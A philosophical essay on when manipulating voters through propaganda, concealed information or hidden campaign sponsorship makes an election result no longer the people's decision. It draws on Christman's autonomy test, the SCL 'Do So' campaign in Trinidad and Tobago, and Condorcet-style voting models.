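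Susser and colleagues describe two kinds of damage from manipulation. It can lead people to act towards ends they have not chosen, as Ruth did when she helped to bring about the pollution of her own water. It can also lead them to act for reasons that are not authentically their own. Because manipulation damages the process of deciding, even a well-meaning manipulator who gets people to eat better does them some harm, although the benefits may outweigh it. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better.

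Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that manipulation always reduces autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app designed to free people from social expectations. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and on reflection she fully endorses the change. They think the app has manipulated her although she remains autonomous. This example is not very convincing, because Cordula knows what the app is for and it gives her reasons she can assess. Klenk's example of a politician who is an insincere environmentalist is better. If she is a manipulator, then people can be manipulated and still cast votes that are their own, and we cannot tell whether a vote is the voter's own by looking only at what the politician did.

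### Christman's test

The philosopher John Christman starts from the person who has been influenced. He proposed his test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
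2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A later version of the test, from Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, puts more weight on how a person would feel about a trait if she knew how she had acquired it. She fails if she would feel deeply alienated from the trait and want to be rid of it. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her. If this would make her disown her devotion, she is not autonomous in that respect. Someone who thinks her parents were too strict but is still content with how she turned out passes the test. The person's reflection must also be free of distortion by drugs, intimidation or an education that left her hardly able to ask questions.

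Christman was thinking mainly of desires, and in 1991 he left open whether the test would work for beliefs. Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012) describes the test as covering how people acquire both desires and beliefs. For beliefs, the test is whether a voter who knew how her belief arose could still accept it as her own.

A voter who learned that the candidate had invented the hospital story could not go on trusting the belief it gave her. Ruth could not go on trusting her belief about the water either once she knew that the owners stood to profit and had held back a study, and she would disown the vote she had based on that belief. Viewers of the Daisy advertisement would differ. One who already thought Goldwater reckless might not mind learning how the campaign had picked its images, while another might feel that somebody had used her fear to steer her. It seems right that the same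 advertisement could make one viewer's vote no longer her own without doing so to another's, and a definition based purely on the campaign's conduct cannot allow for this.

The test works less well for beliefs than for desires, because people give up a belief when they find out that it is false, whatever caused the mistake. Ruth would also have changed her mind if the study had got lost in the post, so her change of mind does not prove that anyone controlled her. To separate control from error, we would have to tell her how the owners chose what to print before telling her what the study found. Even then, she would probably object that someone else had arranged her opinion for her, which she could not say if the study had simply been lost.

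People can also be wrong about what moved them. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin but persuades himself that he feels only friendly concern. Similarly, a voter might believe she chose a candidate for his tax plan when she was really swayed by an advertisement.

The most serious difficulty arises when influence changes a voter's aims. After ten years of stories about the town's mining past, a resident might learn exactly what the owners had been doing and still be glad that she cares about mining. Christman's rule against distorted reflection deals with torture and indoctrination, which are much more severe than a slanted local newspaper. He admits that the rule needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some extent. If the resident has met other points of view and still endorses her new aims, it is reasonable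 to call them hers, since outside influences shape everybody's values. But in a town with one newspaper, she may never have met other points of view.

### Propaganda in a good cause

Stanley (2015), in *How Propaganda Works*, offers a reason why some beliefs survive this kind of reflection. He argues that harmful propaganda exploits and strengthens flawed ideologies, some of which are rigid beliefs that people use to justify undeserved privileges. He begins with Victor Klemperer, a Jewish professor who survived the Nazi period in Dresden and later joined discussions with young Germans. They seemed to be making sense of democracy and humanitarianism until somebody mentioned heroism, a word the Nazis had given their own associations, and then everything became "blurred". Giving them more facts would not have been enough to help them.

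Stanley's central idea is undermining propaganda, which Wood (2016) explains in *Propaganda and Democracy* as communication that claims to favour an ideal while subtly working against it. The quarry owners would have used it if they had run a campaign called "Let the town decide" while hiding the study. Staying silent about the study would not qualify on its own, because the owners would not be claiming to favour an ideal. When the ideal is democratic, Stanley calls this propaganda demagoguery. He contrasts it with civic rhetoric, which strengthens democratic ideals and may repair flawed beliefs.

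Stanley also holds that demagoguery is wrong even when the goal is good. His example, in the chapter *Propaganda in Liberal Democracy*, is the phrase "fiscal cliff". Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, popularised it in 2012 to warn of large tax rises and spending cuts due at the same time. These would have hurt the economy but almost eliminated the deficit. In a poll, 47 per cent of the public thought that going over the cliff would increase the deficit, and only 14 per cent knew that it would reduce it. Stanley thinks that Bernanke relied on people's false belief that government debt works like household debt, and that the confusion made possible a political crisis over the debt ceiling in October 2013, which led to the loss of an estimated 750,000 jobs.

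Two words are weak evidence for such a serious charge. Stanley concedes that he is speculating that Bernanke expected people to misunderstand. The poll figures do not show that the phrase caused the confusion, because people may have been just as confused about deficits before they heard it. Stanley also mentions that some Republicans in the autumn of 2013 were trying to shut down the government to stop a health care law, so confusion about deficits was at most one cause of the trouble.

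Wood defines propaganda as persuasion for political purposes, which may be true and sincere. Two African American thinkers, W. E. B. Du Bois and Alain Locke, had earlier disagreed about whether propaganda can do good. Du Bois held that propaganda in art could encourage self-respect among African Americans. Locke replied that propaganda has to work with the ideas its audience already has, so it can never change the terms of a debate. Wood compares this with Plato's complaint that orators merely play on what people already believe. He agrees with Du Bois that propaganda can do good, but thinks Locke was right to worry.

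Christman's test helps to separate these cases. A reader who learns that an author wrote a story to build up her self-respect has little reason to disown it, but someone who learns that an official let her misunderstand the deficit has good reason to disown her opinion about it. Both messages might serve a good cause, but only the official's depends on the audience being mistaken.

### Honest mistakes, chosen bias and lies that change nothing

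Suppose a neighbour misreads a council report and tells Ruth, in good faith, that a candidate voted to close the hospital. Susser and colleagues and Whitfield require manipulation to be intentional, so on their definitions the neighbour has not manipulated her. Klenk's more recent work allows for unwitting manipulation. He argues that people often share fake news to show which side they are on, without caring whether it gives anyone a reason to believe it. He applies the same idea to systems that recommend videos purely to keep people watching. Ruth's neighbour, however, was not indifferent in this way, because the neighbour was trying to inform her and made a mistake.

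As with the study lost in the post, Ruth would be mistaken but not controlled, so her vote would still be authentically hers. It might still fall short on competence, which for Christman requires, among other things, "access to minimally accurate information". A voter who is wrong about almost everything may therefore lack autonomy even though nobody has steered her, but being wrong about one hospital is probably not enough. If the neighbour was repeating a story that the candidate's rival had made up, the rival has indirectly controlled Ruth's belief, even though the neighbour is innocent.

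Some voters choose one-sided news, as when a busy person reads only her party's newspaper because she trusts the party's judgement. Christman argued in 1991 that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, someone could autonomously want to form her choices in that way, and that such a person should count as autonomous. Ware accepts that people may want others to steer them without their noticing, but insists that we still judge the process to be bad if it stops them from acting as self-determining agents.

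One of Klenk's examples suggests that the two views can be reconciled, because a person may accept an influence without accepting all of its effects. Marianne is a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away angrier with the left. She decided for herself whom to follow, but she may not endorse the anger that results.

It also does not cover what she could not have expected. Someone who picks a conservative newspaper expects unfriendly coverage of tax rises, but she has not agreed to let its owners hide a study of her drinking water. Her choice does make the concealment harder to discover, since Noggle observes that partisan outlets are less likely to help their audiences recognise manipulation by their own side. Ruth did not even choose her source of news.

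Finally, deception may make no difference to how someone votes. The owners hid the study from the 35 residents who voted against the quarry as well as from the 55 who voted for it. On Goodin's definition, the owners did not manipulate the 35, because these residents voted as they would have anyway. Susser and colleagues locate the harm in the process of deciding, so for them an unchanged vote does not rule out manipulation. Whitfield counts even an attempt as manipulation, and the owners presumably hoped that everyone would vote yes.

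Christman's test gives different results for the belief and the vote. If the 35 voters read the study, they would disown their belief that the water was safe, but they would be more confident than before that they had voted correctly.

A voter who backed a candidate because of the hospital lie, but would otherwise have backed the same candidate over taxes, is a harder case. She acted on a reason that somebody else had planted. Once she knew the truth, she could still accept her vote, but for a reason that had played no part in it at the time. She can call the vote her own, but only by luck. The quarry owners therefore wronged all 90 of their neighbours, although only 55 of them cast votes they would disown.

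## When manipulated votes stop counting as the people's decision

Ruth would disown her vote if she found out how the owners had misled her. Hers is only one vote, but a small share of votes like hers can decide an election. Suppose that a million people are about to vote, and candidate B is on course to beat candidate A by 510,000 votes to 490,000, or 2 points. If 10,001 of B's supporters switch to A, A wins by two votes. Just over 1 per cent of voters can overturn a 2-point lead because each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A.

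Now suppose that these people switched because they believed a lie spread by A's campaign. The lie decided the election, although about 99 per cent of voters voted as they would have anyway. If it reached all of B's supporters, it had to persuade only 2 per cent of them. If it reached one in five, it had to persuade about 10 per cent of those it reached. A campaign that persuades B's supporters to stay at home has to affect twice as many people, because each abstention takes a vote from B without giving one to A.

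A won by two votes, so anything else that shifted a few votes towards A was just as decisive as the lie, such as rain in a district that favoured B or an accurate story about B's tax plans. Nobody thinks rain stops a result from being the people's decision. Anyone who thinks the lie does has to explain the difference, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

### The procedural position

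On the procedural position, a result is the people's decision if everyone had an equal vote and officials counted the votes honestly, whatever the voters believed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes close to this view. *Securing Democracies* (2026) quotes its statement that the people's will is the basis of a government's authority and is expressed in "periodic and genuine elections" with universal and equal suffrage and a secret vote. Apart from "genuine", these conditions concern how people vote, not what they know.

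The best argument for this position is that somebody would otherwise have to decide which votes to discount, and that person would have more power over the result than any voter. The losers of a close election can nearly always find 1 per cent of voters who believed something false. If they could reject the result for that reason, elections would settle very little.

*Does this democracy work* (2025) offers some support, arguing that judging how well a democracy's inputs and mechanisms track justice is as hard as judging its decisions. If so, people who cannot agree on whether Brexit was right are unlikely to agree on whether the British electorate was in a fit state to decide it. This difficulty is serious when judging a whole campaign but smaller when judging a single fact. The quarry town could establish that the owners hid the study without agreeing on whether to have a quarry.

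The procedural position also accepts too many results as the people's decision. Under it, a ruler who owned every news outlet could convince the country that his only rival was a murderer, hold an honest count every four years and claim to be the people's choice each time. Proceduralists reject votes cast under threat because a threatened voter's ballot does not show what she wants. Ruth's ballot did not show that she wanted clean water either, so proceduralists need a reason to protect voters from threats but not from lies.

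Proceduralists have a practical reason to treat threats and lies differently, because a secret ballot is cheap and stops most threats, while nothing comparable stops lies. This is a good reason to treat the result as binding, but it does not show that the people made the decision. A proceduralist could instead require equal treatment in the debate before the vote as well as at the ballot box, but this is close to the equality position described below.

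### The independence position

Assaf Sharon's *Populism and democracy* (2019) starts from the ideal of collective self-government. In a passage quoted by Noggle, Sharon objects to manipulated opinions because they "express no independent will", and so are not really judgements, not because they are ignorant or selfish. If a lobby has produced voters' opinions, counting their votes measures how successful the lobby was.

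This explains why the lie differs from the rain. By lying, the campaign put its own will in place of the voters', whereas the rain was not anyone's attempt to decide who should win.

The political scientist James Fishkin hopes that organised deliberation can restore an independent will. In his words, "the cure for Madison Avenue is a dose of Madison". (Madison Avenue was the home of American advertising, and James Madison helped to write the US constitution.) Sharon is doubtful, because open discussion gives manipulators another opportunity, even when the public is competent. Noggle adds that manipulation may already have distorted people's opinions before the discussion starts. In the quarry town, a public meeting would have helped only if somebody there had been willing to mention the study, and the ten people who had read it would have been there to argue for the jobs.

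The hardest question for Sharon is how many opinions have to be manipulated before a vote stops being the people's decision. If one is enough, no large election has ever been the people's decision. If it takes more than half of the votes, manipulating the 10,001 switchers would not stop the result from being the people's decision. The quarry vote would also still be the people's decision if the owners had misled only 41 of their neighbours, although that would have been enough for the owners to win.

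It seems more sensible to ask whether the manipulation changed the result. This test covers both cases, but it makes the answer depend partly on luck. The same lie, believed by the same 10,001 people, takes the decision away from the electorate if B was ahead by 2 points but not if B was ahead by 5. This is less strange than it sounds, because the lie wrongs the people who believed it in either case but changes who governs in only one. The greater problem is that nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the lie.

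### Being misled by nobody in particular

Some recent writers are less concerned with whether anyone manipulated the voters. The political theorist Michele Giavazzi, in *On the Delegitimising Force of Democracy's Epistemic Dysfunctions*, argues that voting is supposed to let citizens jointly author decisions that they can acknowledge as their own. He thinks equality and inclusive debate are not enough for this, because people's political beliefs also need a meaningful connection to the issues they are voting on. Propaganda can break that connection, and so can widespread ignorance. On this view, the quarry town's decision would not properly be its own even if the study had been lost by accident.

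In *Misinformation, Disinformation and Electoral Distortion*, Hill, Blazejak and Chitrarasu (2026) apply a similar standard to Australia's 2023 referendum on the Voice, an Indigenous advisory body. They hold that an outcome is authentic, and therefore legitimate, only if voters based their choices on robust and accurate information. They found misleading claims in politicians' speeches, in the official pamphlets posted to voters and on TikTok, along with false stories that the electoral authorities were interfering with the vote.

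Few elections could meet that standard. It also makes legitimacy depend on authenticity, so a country would have no binding result whenever its voters were badly informed. The presence of false claims does not show that they decided the result. *Disinformation, Democracy and the Myth of the Informed Citizen* (2026) argues that the evidence for disinformation having materially changed democratic outcomes is much weaker than the policy debate suggests. Lepoutre (2026), in *Democratic Falsehoods*, accepts that disinformation can change election results but argues that some falsehoods are fairly harmless and others can even improve public debate.

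In *Citizens' Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Giavazzi draws a further conclusion from the idea of joint authorship. If voting is something citizens do together, they owe it to one another to vote responsibly, so a state could make the right to vote conditional on attending periodic training in politics. He prefers this to a competence test because it excludes fewer people, but he warns that politically motivated organisers might take over the training.

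Rules that make voters responsible for their own ignorance can give even more power to the people who caused it. If the quarry town had tested its voters on what the quarry would do to the water, only the ten owners would have passed. Training the voters would have been fairer, but the trainers would also have needed the study.

### The equality position

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Thomas Christiano argues that manipulation is a problem of unequal power. He starts from the principle that people should have equal effective political power, except where inequality gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have. Equal votes and equal rights to speak and stand for office would be enough if everyone were fully informed. In practice, people also need informational power, which includes the ability to find, understand and spread political information. Christiano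 compares a voter without such knowledge to someone who has a car but cannot drive it and does not know where to go.

Most voters have little informational power because they have little time. They look for information until finding more no longer seems worth the effort, as people do when searching for a flat. How far they get depends on what they have already picked up, without searching for it, at school, at work and from friends.

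To show how this produces inequality, Christiano adapts a model from the economist Anthony Downs and imagines a society where employers and employees mix mainly within their own group. Employers have to follow law and politics to do their jobs, and they learn more from one another. Employees follow orders and learn little about politics from their work or from friends in similar jobs. They are no less intelligent and may understand their own interests well, but they know less about how politics affects those interests. They also get less practice in telling good sources from bad ones, and may not realise what they are missing.

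People with money can take advantage of this. Christiano calls it objective manipulation when a person or group influences many people by exploiting flaws in their reasoning, expects to succeed with only some of them, and those people are not to blame for being vulnerable. The effect on each person can be tiny. A message that makes each of ten million people 0.1 per cent more likely to do something will lead ten thousand of them to do it. (Christiano writes ".001 percent", which would produce only a hundred.)

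On this account, the lie differs from the rain because it gives some citizens power over others. The account also explains why Ruth is not to blame for what she did not know. If the study had been in the public library and the newspaper had said so, a resident who had time to read it but didn't would have been to blame for her own ignorance. Christiano does not count such people as victims of inequality, although he accepts that whoever misleads them may still act wrongly.

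Adding more newspapers would not necessarily help. If each one is one-sided, someone who has time to read only one gains little from having ten to choose from. Shira Ahissar, in *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, argues that people have a limited "cognitive budget" for taking in information. They need variety within what they can take in together.

Christiano proposes better schools in poor areas, stronger unions and more say for workers in how firms are run, partly because workers who have a say would need to learn about law and politics. He cites studies that found union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs, but these studies do not test whether the better-informed members are harder to manipulate. He describes his whole account as extremely speculative.

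The equality position is more useful for criticizing a society than for judging a particular vote. Informational power is unequal in almost every election, and Christiano does not say how much inequality it takes before a result is no longer the people's decision. His position is also hard to apply when manipulators are evenly matched. Suppose two groups of equal size and wealth each own a newspaper, and each deceives the other group's members. The groups have equal power, but the result depends on whose lies worked better. Christiano could reply that everyone has a right to the conditions for informed participation, but the complaint would then no longer be about inequality.

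### The collective authenticity position

In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, the philosophers Pham, Rubel and Castro argue that somebody can manipulate a group even when few or none of its members have lost their autonomy. Online campaigns rarely do much to any one person. Content from the Internet Research Agency, an influence operation supported by the Russian state, reached 126 million people on Facebook without taking away their ability to think for themselves.

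Pham and colleagues extend Klenk's definition to groups, so that a manipulator tries to move a group without caring whether the tactic reveals any reasons the group has. They call manipulation "emergent" if it cannot be reduced to the manipulation of individuals, does not depend on which individuals it affects, and uses things only groups can do, such as mobilising. The campaign against B would meet the second condition, because affecting any 10,001 of B's 510,000 supporters would have had the same result.

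They describe two forms of emergent manipulation, which can occur together:

- Stochastic manipulation reaches a large number of people in the expectation that it will change the behaviour of only a few, which is all the manipulator needs. It works better if the audience is already inclined to agree.
- Fragmented manipulation reaches people through local sources that they trust, and these sources may not know whose work they are doing. It appears to come from a genuine social movement, although a central group with a hidden purpose has produced it.

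The Internet Research Agency's pages are an example of the fragmented kind. They had names such as "Blacktivist" and "Secured Borders" and looked like the work of American activists.

Pham and colleagues then apply Christman's test to groups, asking how far a group would feel alienated from its own decision. They imagine an assembly of sensible, well-informed people who all want to build something like a clinic. Vague rumours spread that some members will not contribute their share. Each member now has reason to doubt that the plan will work, so the assembly votes down a project that all its members want.

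This is a good example of a group failing without anybody reasoning badly, but it does not quite separate the group from its members, because any member who discovered that the others would have contributed could disown her own vote. The members were badly informed about one another, though not about clinics.

### The "Do So" campaign in Trinidad and Tobago

Pham and colleagues' main real-world case is the May 2010 general election in Trinidad and Tobago. Of the country's two large ethnic groups, Afro-Trinidadians mostly back the People's National Movement (PNM), which was then in government, and Indo-Trinidadians mostly back the United National Congress (UNC).

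That March, Percy Villafana, an 81-year-old pensioner, crossed his arms and refused to let Prime Minister Patrick Manning into his yard during a walkabout. According to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Percy Villafana's 'Do So'*, the gesture soon appeared on T-shirts, inspired calypso songs and gained a Facebook page with more than 7,000 followers.

It also attracted SCL, a British election consultancy and the parent company of Cambridge Analytica. Delić and Bassant's *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed "Election Engineering" Campaign in Trinidad* reconstructs what happened from leaked emails and an interview with Sven Hughes, SCL's former head of elections. Hughes drew a pair of crossed black arms above the words "DO SO!" on a yellow background, the colour of the UNC's coalition. SCL spread the message through graffiti, billboards and music videos. A former SCL employee told the FBI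 in a written statement that the money came from Jack Warner, a football official and UNC politician. The emails mention payments of $62,000 for SCL and $15,000 for a licence fee. Warner's lawyer sent the firm a list of marginal constituencies to concentrate on. Global Voices reports that most citizens at the time thought Villafana had simply inspired the campaign.

Alexander Nix, who worked for SCL and later ran Cambridge Analytica, said in a recorded sales presentation that the plan was to make all young people apathetic about voting. Young Afro-Trinidadians would stay at home, but young Indo-Trinidadians would obey their parents and vote. By his account, this produced a turnout difference of about 40 per cent among people aged 18 to 35 and swung "a very close" election by about 6 per cent.

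Hughes denies that the campaign targeted voters by race and says it was meant to encourage people to stand up to Manning. But Delić and Bassant obtained an SCL polling report for the UNC, which says the campaign was designed to focus on Afro-Trinidadian voters. This makes Nix's account of the intention more believable than Hughes's.

Nix's account of the effect is much less believable. The election was not close. *Election for Trinidad and Tobago House of Representatives*, from IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, gives the UNC's coalition 59.8 per cent of the vote and the PNM 39.5. If 6 per cent of voters had switched back to the PNM, the coalition would still have led by 53.8 to 45.5. Turnout also rose, according to IFES, from 66.03 per cent in 2007 to 69.88 in 2010. Young Afro-Trinidadians may still have stayed at home in large numbers while other people voted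 more, but the total shows no sign of widespread apathy.

Seats matter more than votes in a first-past-the-post system, and a small shift in marginal constituencies can have a large effect. The coalition won 29 seats to the PNM's 12, so the PNM would have needed nine more for a majority. But a simpler explanation for why so many seats changed hands is that two of the PNM's rivals had stopped competing with each other. In 2007, the UNC and a new party, the Congress of the People, ran against each other as well as against the PNM, as Global Voices' *Trinidad and Tobago* (2007) reported. By 2010 both belonged to one alliance, which the Political Database of the Americas' *Trinidad and Tobago / Trinidad y Tobago* (2010) lists as the People's Partnership.

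The message was also less clear than Nix suggested. Villafana appeared at an opposition rally, told the crowd to "vote, vote, vote" for the UNC, and then crossed his arms. Some people who saw the symbol must have taken it as a reason to vote Manning out.

Nix was trying to win clients, and his firm had a habit of claiming credit. Rappler's *Cambridge Analytica's parent firm claims it won 2010 election for PH president* describes a similar claim about the Philippines, where insiders from the winning campaign said they knew nothing of SCL's involvement. So the 6 per cent is best treated as a sales claim. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that Nix exaggerates and that the effects of such campaigns are unclear, but they later repeat the figure as "6% of voters", which is not the same as a 6 per cent swing.

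### Whether young voters were alienated as a group

"Do So" fits both forms of emergent manipulation. SCL addressed young people in general and needed only some of them to stay at home. It also hid its part in the movement. Pham and colleagues call this "distorted amplification" because the movement had begun without SCL. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) describes astroturfing as simulating the authenticity of citizens who work together of their own accord. Ordinary astroturfing can also involve inventing the citizens.

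Pham and colleagues argue that individual young people might have been able to accept abstaining as part of their own life story, but that young voters as a group could not have. This need not imply that groups have minds. A young Afro-Trinidadian could honestly say that her one vote would have changed nothing and that no party had earned it. But if thousands like her stayed home and so helped a party that most of them opposed to win, they might all regret what they had done together.

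It is less clear which group is supposed to do the reflecting. "Young voters" included the young Indo-Trinidadians who, by Nix's account, voted and got the government they wanted. The whole electorate chose the government, and most people who voted chose the winning side. Young Afro-Trinidadians are the most likely to feel alienated, but if they are the group that counts, we need to know why their view should settle whether the country's decision was authentic.

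Individual abstainers may not have been as content as Pham and colleagues suppose. Someone who stayed at home to rebel would probably feel tricked on learning that a politician from the other side had paid for the graffiti. She would then fail Christman's test as an individual, so we would not need a separate test for groups.

Pham and colleagues call campaigns like this a "drag" on legitimacy, which suggests that the damage is a matter of degree. They do not argue that the result was void. Their definition of manipulation requires only an aim, so SCL could have manipulated young voters without changing a single vote. But they also claim that "Do So" prevented the election from properly reflecting the democratic will, which it could have done only if it had some effect.

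### Ordinary turnout campaigns

A party that reminds its supporters to vote also contacts many people, expects to move only a few, and tells them something they already agree with, so these reminders have every feature of stochastic manipulation that Pham and colleagues list. Christiano points out that door-to-door campaigners have long recorded whom they have spoken to so that they can remind their own side to vote and leave the other side alone. If such reminders counted as manipulation, almost every modern election would involve it.

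Pham and colleagues can reply that stochastic manipulation, like any manipulation, requires disregarding the group's reasons. A leaflet saying that the party lost the seat by 40 votes last time gives its supporters a good reason to turn out. But campaigns often choose their leaflets by testing which wording brings in the most votes. If a party would have been just as willing to use a misleading leaflet, the party meets the definition even when the version that tested best is accurate. Christiano rejects a similar account of individual manipulation because someone willing to use bad reasons may in fact have given good ones.

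Pham and colleagues also say that "Do So" was manipulative because SCL was indifferent to young people's interest in voting and made them less likely to vote. This standard would excuse most turnout drives, but condemning every campaign for abstention would be wrong. An opposition party may openly call for a boycott because it believes the government will rig the count, and its supporters can judge that reason for themselves.

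The boycott differs from "Do So" mainly in that its supporters know who is asking them to stay at home and why. This suggests that fragmented manipulation is the more useful of the two ideas. All mass politics involves reaching many people to move a few, but concealing a campaign's sponsor denies voters a fact they would want to know. The drawback is that hiding a sponsor is a fairly ordinary kind of deception, and it works on individuals.

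### The four positions and the quarry

In the original quarry vote, the owners misled 55 people, so there was no need to look beyond individuals. Now suppose the town is more evenly divided and would vote 51 to 49 against the quarry if everyone read the study. The owners hide it, two people change their votes as a result, and the quarry wins 51 to 49. The table compares these two cases with the one in which the study gets lost in the post.

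| Position | Owners hide the study and change 55 votes | Owners hide the study and change two votes | Study lost in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The town's decision | The town's decision | The town's decision |
| Independence | Not the town's decision | Not the town's decision, if it is enough that the result changed | The town's decision, though a mistaken one |
| Equality | The owners violated political equality | The same violation | No manipulation, though the owners still have more power |
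| Collective authenticity | Not the town's decision | Not the town's decision, although almost every vote was the voter's own | Probably the town's decision, because residents could accept it as an honest mistake |

Giavazzi, along with Hill and colleagues, would disagree with the last column, because the residents still lacked the information they needed.

The positions divide differently if the owners publish the study but have spent ten years teaching people to care more about mining than about water. A proceduralist would still have no objection. Sharon's argument counts against the result, because the owners manufactured the opinions behind it. So does Christiano's, if the owners exploited readers who had no other source of news. Under collective authenticity, as under Christman's test, the decision would still be the people's own if they endorsed their new aims after learning how the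 newspaper had shaped those aims.

In the simpler case of the hidden study, the independence position gives the most convincing answer about whose decision it was. The owners' will replaced the town's and changed the result. The procedural position is more convincing about what should happen next, since the clerk should not discard 55 ballots because he thinks he knows what the voters really wanted. The town could leave the result in force, publish the study and vote again before anyone starts digging.

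## Mathematical models of how a few can steer a majority by controlling information

The quarry owners' neighbours trusted their newspaper, but many real voters know that a newspaper or website favours one side, and they have some information of their own. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models to work out how far a few people could steer voters like these. Most of the models start from a theorem that seems to show that steering them should be very difficult.

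### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a vote between two options, one of which is correct. In the quarry town, we can treat the informed majority decision, the option that would win if everyone knew the relevant facts, as the correct one. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Each voter has the same probability, p, of choosing the correct option, and p is more than half.
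- Voters make their mistakes independently, so one voter's mistake tells us nothing about whether another voter is mistaken too.

A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of voters, n, the probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

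C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432 and the chance that all three are right is 0.216, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

Suppose each person has a 0.6 probability of being right with the usual mixture of news, and concealing a few facts lowers this to 0.45. The table shows how often the majority would be right.

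| Number of voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

With 101 voters, a fall of 15 percentage points in each person's chance of being right lowers the majority's chance from 98 per cent to 16. Adding voters then lowers it further. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that, as the electorate grows, the majority's chance of being right goes to 1 if each voter's chance is above half, but to 0 if it is below half. In the quarry vote, only 35 of the 90 residents who did not own the newspaper (39 per cent) voted as they would have if informed. A town ten times the size would have made the same mistake if everyone in it read the same paper.

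### Why a shared newspaper breaks the theorem

A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but it does not make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences many voters at once, such as shared evidence, correlates their votes. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in a courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, adding jurors will not help, because they will all hear the same lie.

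Suppose a town's only newspaper covers three issues out of four accurately and misleads its readers about the fourth. Each reader has a 70 per cent chance of being right when the coverage is accurate and a 30 per cent chance when it is misleading, so on average she is right 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). If readers' mistakes were independent, a majority of 101 of them would be right 98 per cent of the time. But they all read the same coverage, so the majority is almost always right when it is accurate and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Overall, the majority is right on only about 75 per cent of issues, even with a million readers.

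If we take the newspaper's coverage as given, readers' remaining mistakes might be independent. But the theorem would then require readers to be right more often than not whatever the newspaper printed, even when it misled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence, and concludes that even a huge group can be only about as reliable as the facts its members share.

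Influential people can do similar damage without owning a newspaper. In one classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability c. Suppose that voters who think for themselves are right 60 per cent of the time and that the leader backs the wrong option. Each voter is then right with probability 0.6 × (1 − c), which falls below half once c is more than one in six. A large electorate will then choose the wrong option, even if most of its members think for themselves.

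### When voters can pool scattered information

Condorcet's voters choose whichever option their own information favours. *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) models a two-candidate election in which each voter has some unreliable private information about a fact that matters to everyone. The voters in this model are strategic, meaning that each considers what must be true for her vote to change the result.

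In this model, the share of voters whose vote depends on their private information shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Even so, Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that the winner is the candidate who would have won if all the private information had been public. Schoenebeck and Tao explain that people with a strong leaning either way vote for their own side whatever they hear, while those whose leaning falls between two cut-off points vote on their information. The committed voters on each side roughly balance, so the few in the middle decide the result.

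A sensible voter may sometimes ignore what she knows. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, give the example of a community voting on restrictions to control a virus. Suppose that everyone wants the restrictions if the virus is dangerous and nobody wants them if it is mild. People tend to exaggerate the danger, so each voter has a 90 per cent chance of hearing that the risk is high if the virus is dangerous, and a 60 per cent chance even if it is mild. If people vote on what they hear, the restrictions will pass either way.

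Now suppose there are 11 voters. One voter's choice affects the result only if the other ten split 5–5. If those ten all vote according to what they heard, an even split is about 135 times as likely when the virus is mild as when it is dangerous (0.24^5 compared with 0.09^5). So unless she had strong reason to fear the virus beforehand, she should vote against the restrictions, even if she has heard that the risk is high.

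If everyone reasoned like this and voted no, their information would go unused, so only some should. If three in ten people voted no regardless and the rest voted on what they had heard, the restrictions would get 63 per cent of the vote when the virus was dangerous and 42 per cent when it was mild, so the majority would be right in both cases. Voters can therefore correct for biased news, provided they know how biased it is.

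*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to groups of voters who coordinate. In a large electorate whose swing voters want the same thing, the vote produces the decision an informed majority would make, provided no group could do better by changing its votes together. If people simply vote on what they have heard, they reach that decision only when the news is not too biased.

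Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that elections generally fail to pool information properly when voters are unsure how other people's preferences are distributed. Opposed interests can also prevent voters from pooling information. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives the example of landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it will raise rents, and tenants want it if it will lower them. When the two groups are close in size and can coordinate, no stable pattern of voting leads to the decision an informed majority would make, because the minority gains by keeping the majority from working out the truth. Under mild assumptions, changing the voting procedure would not help.

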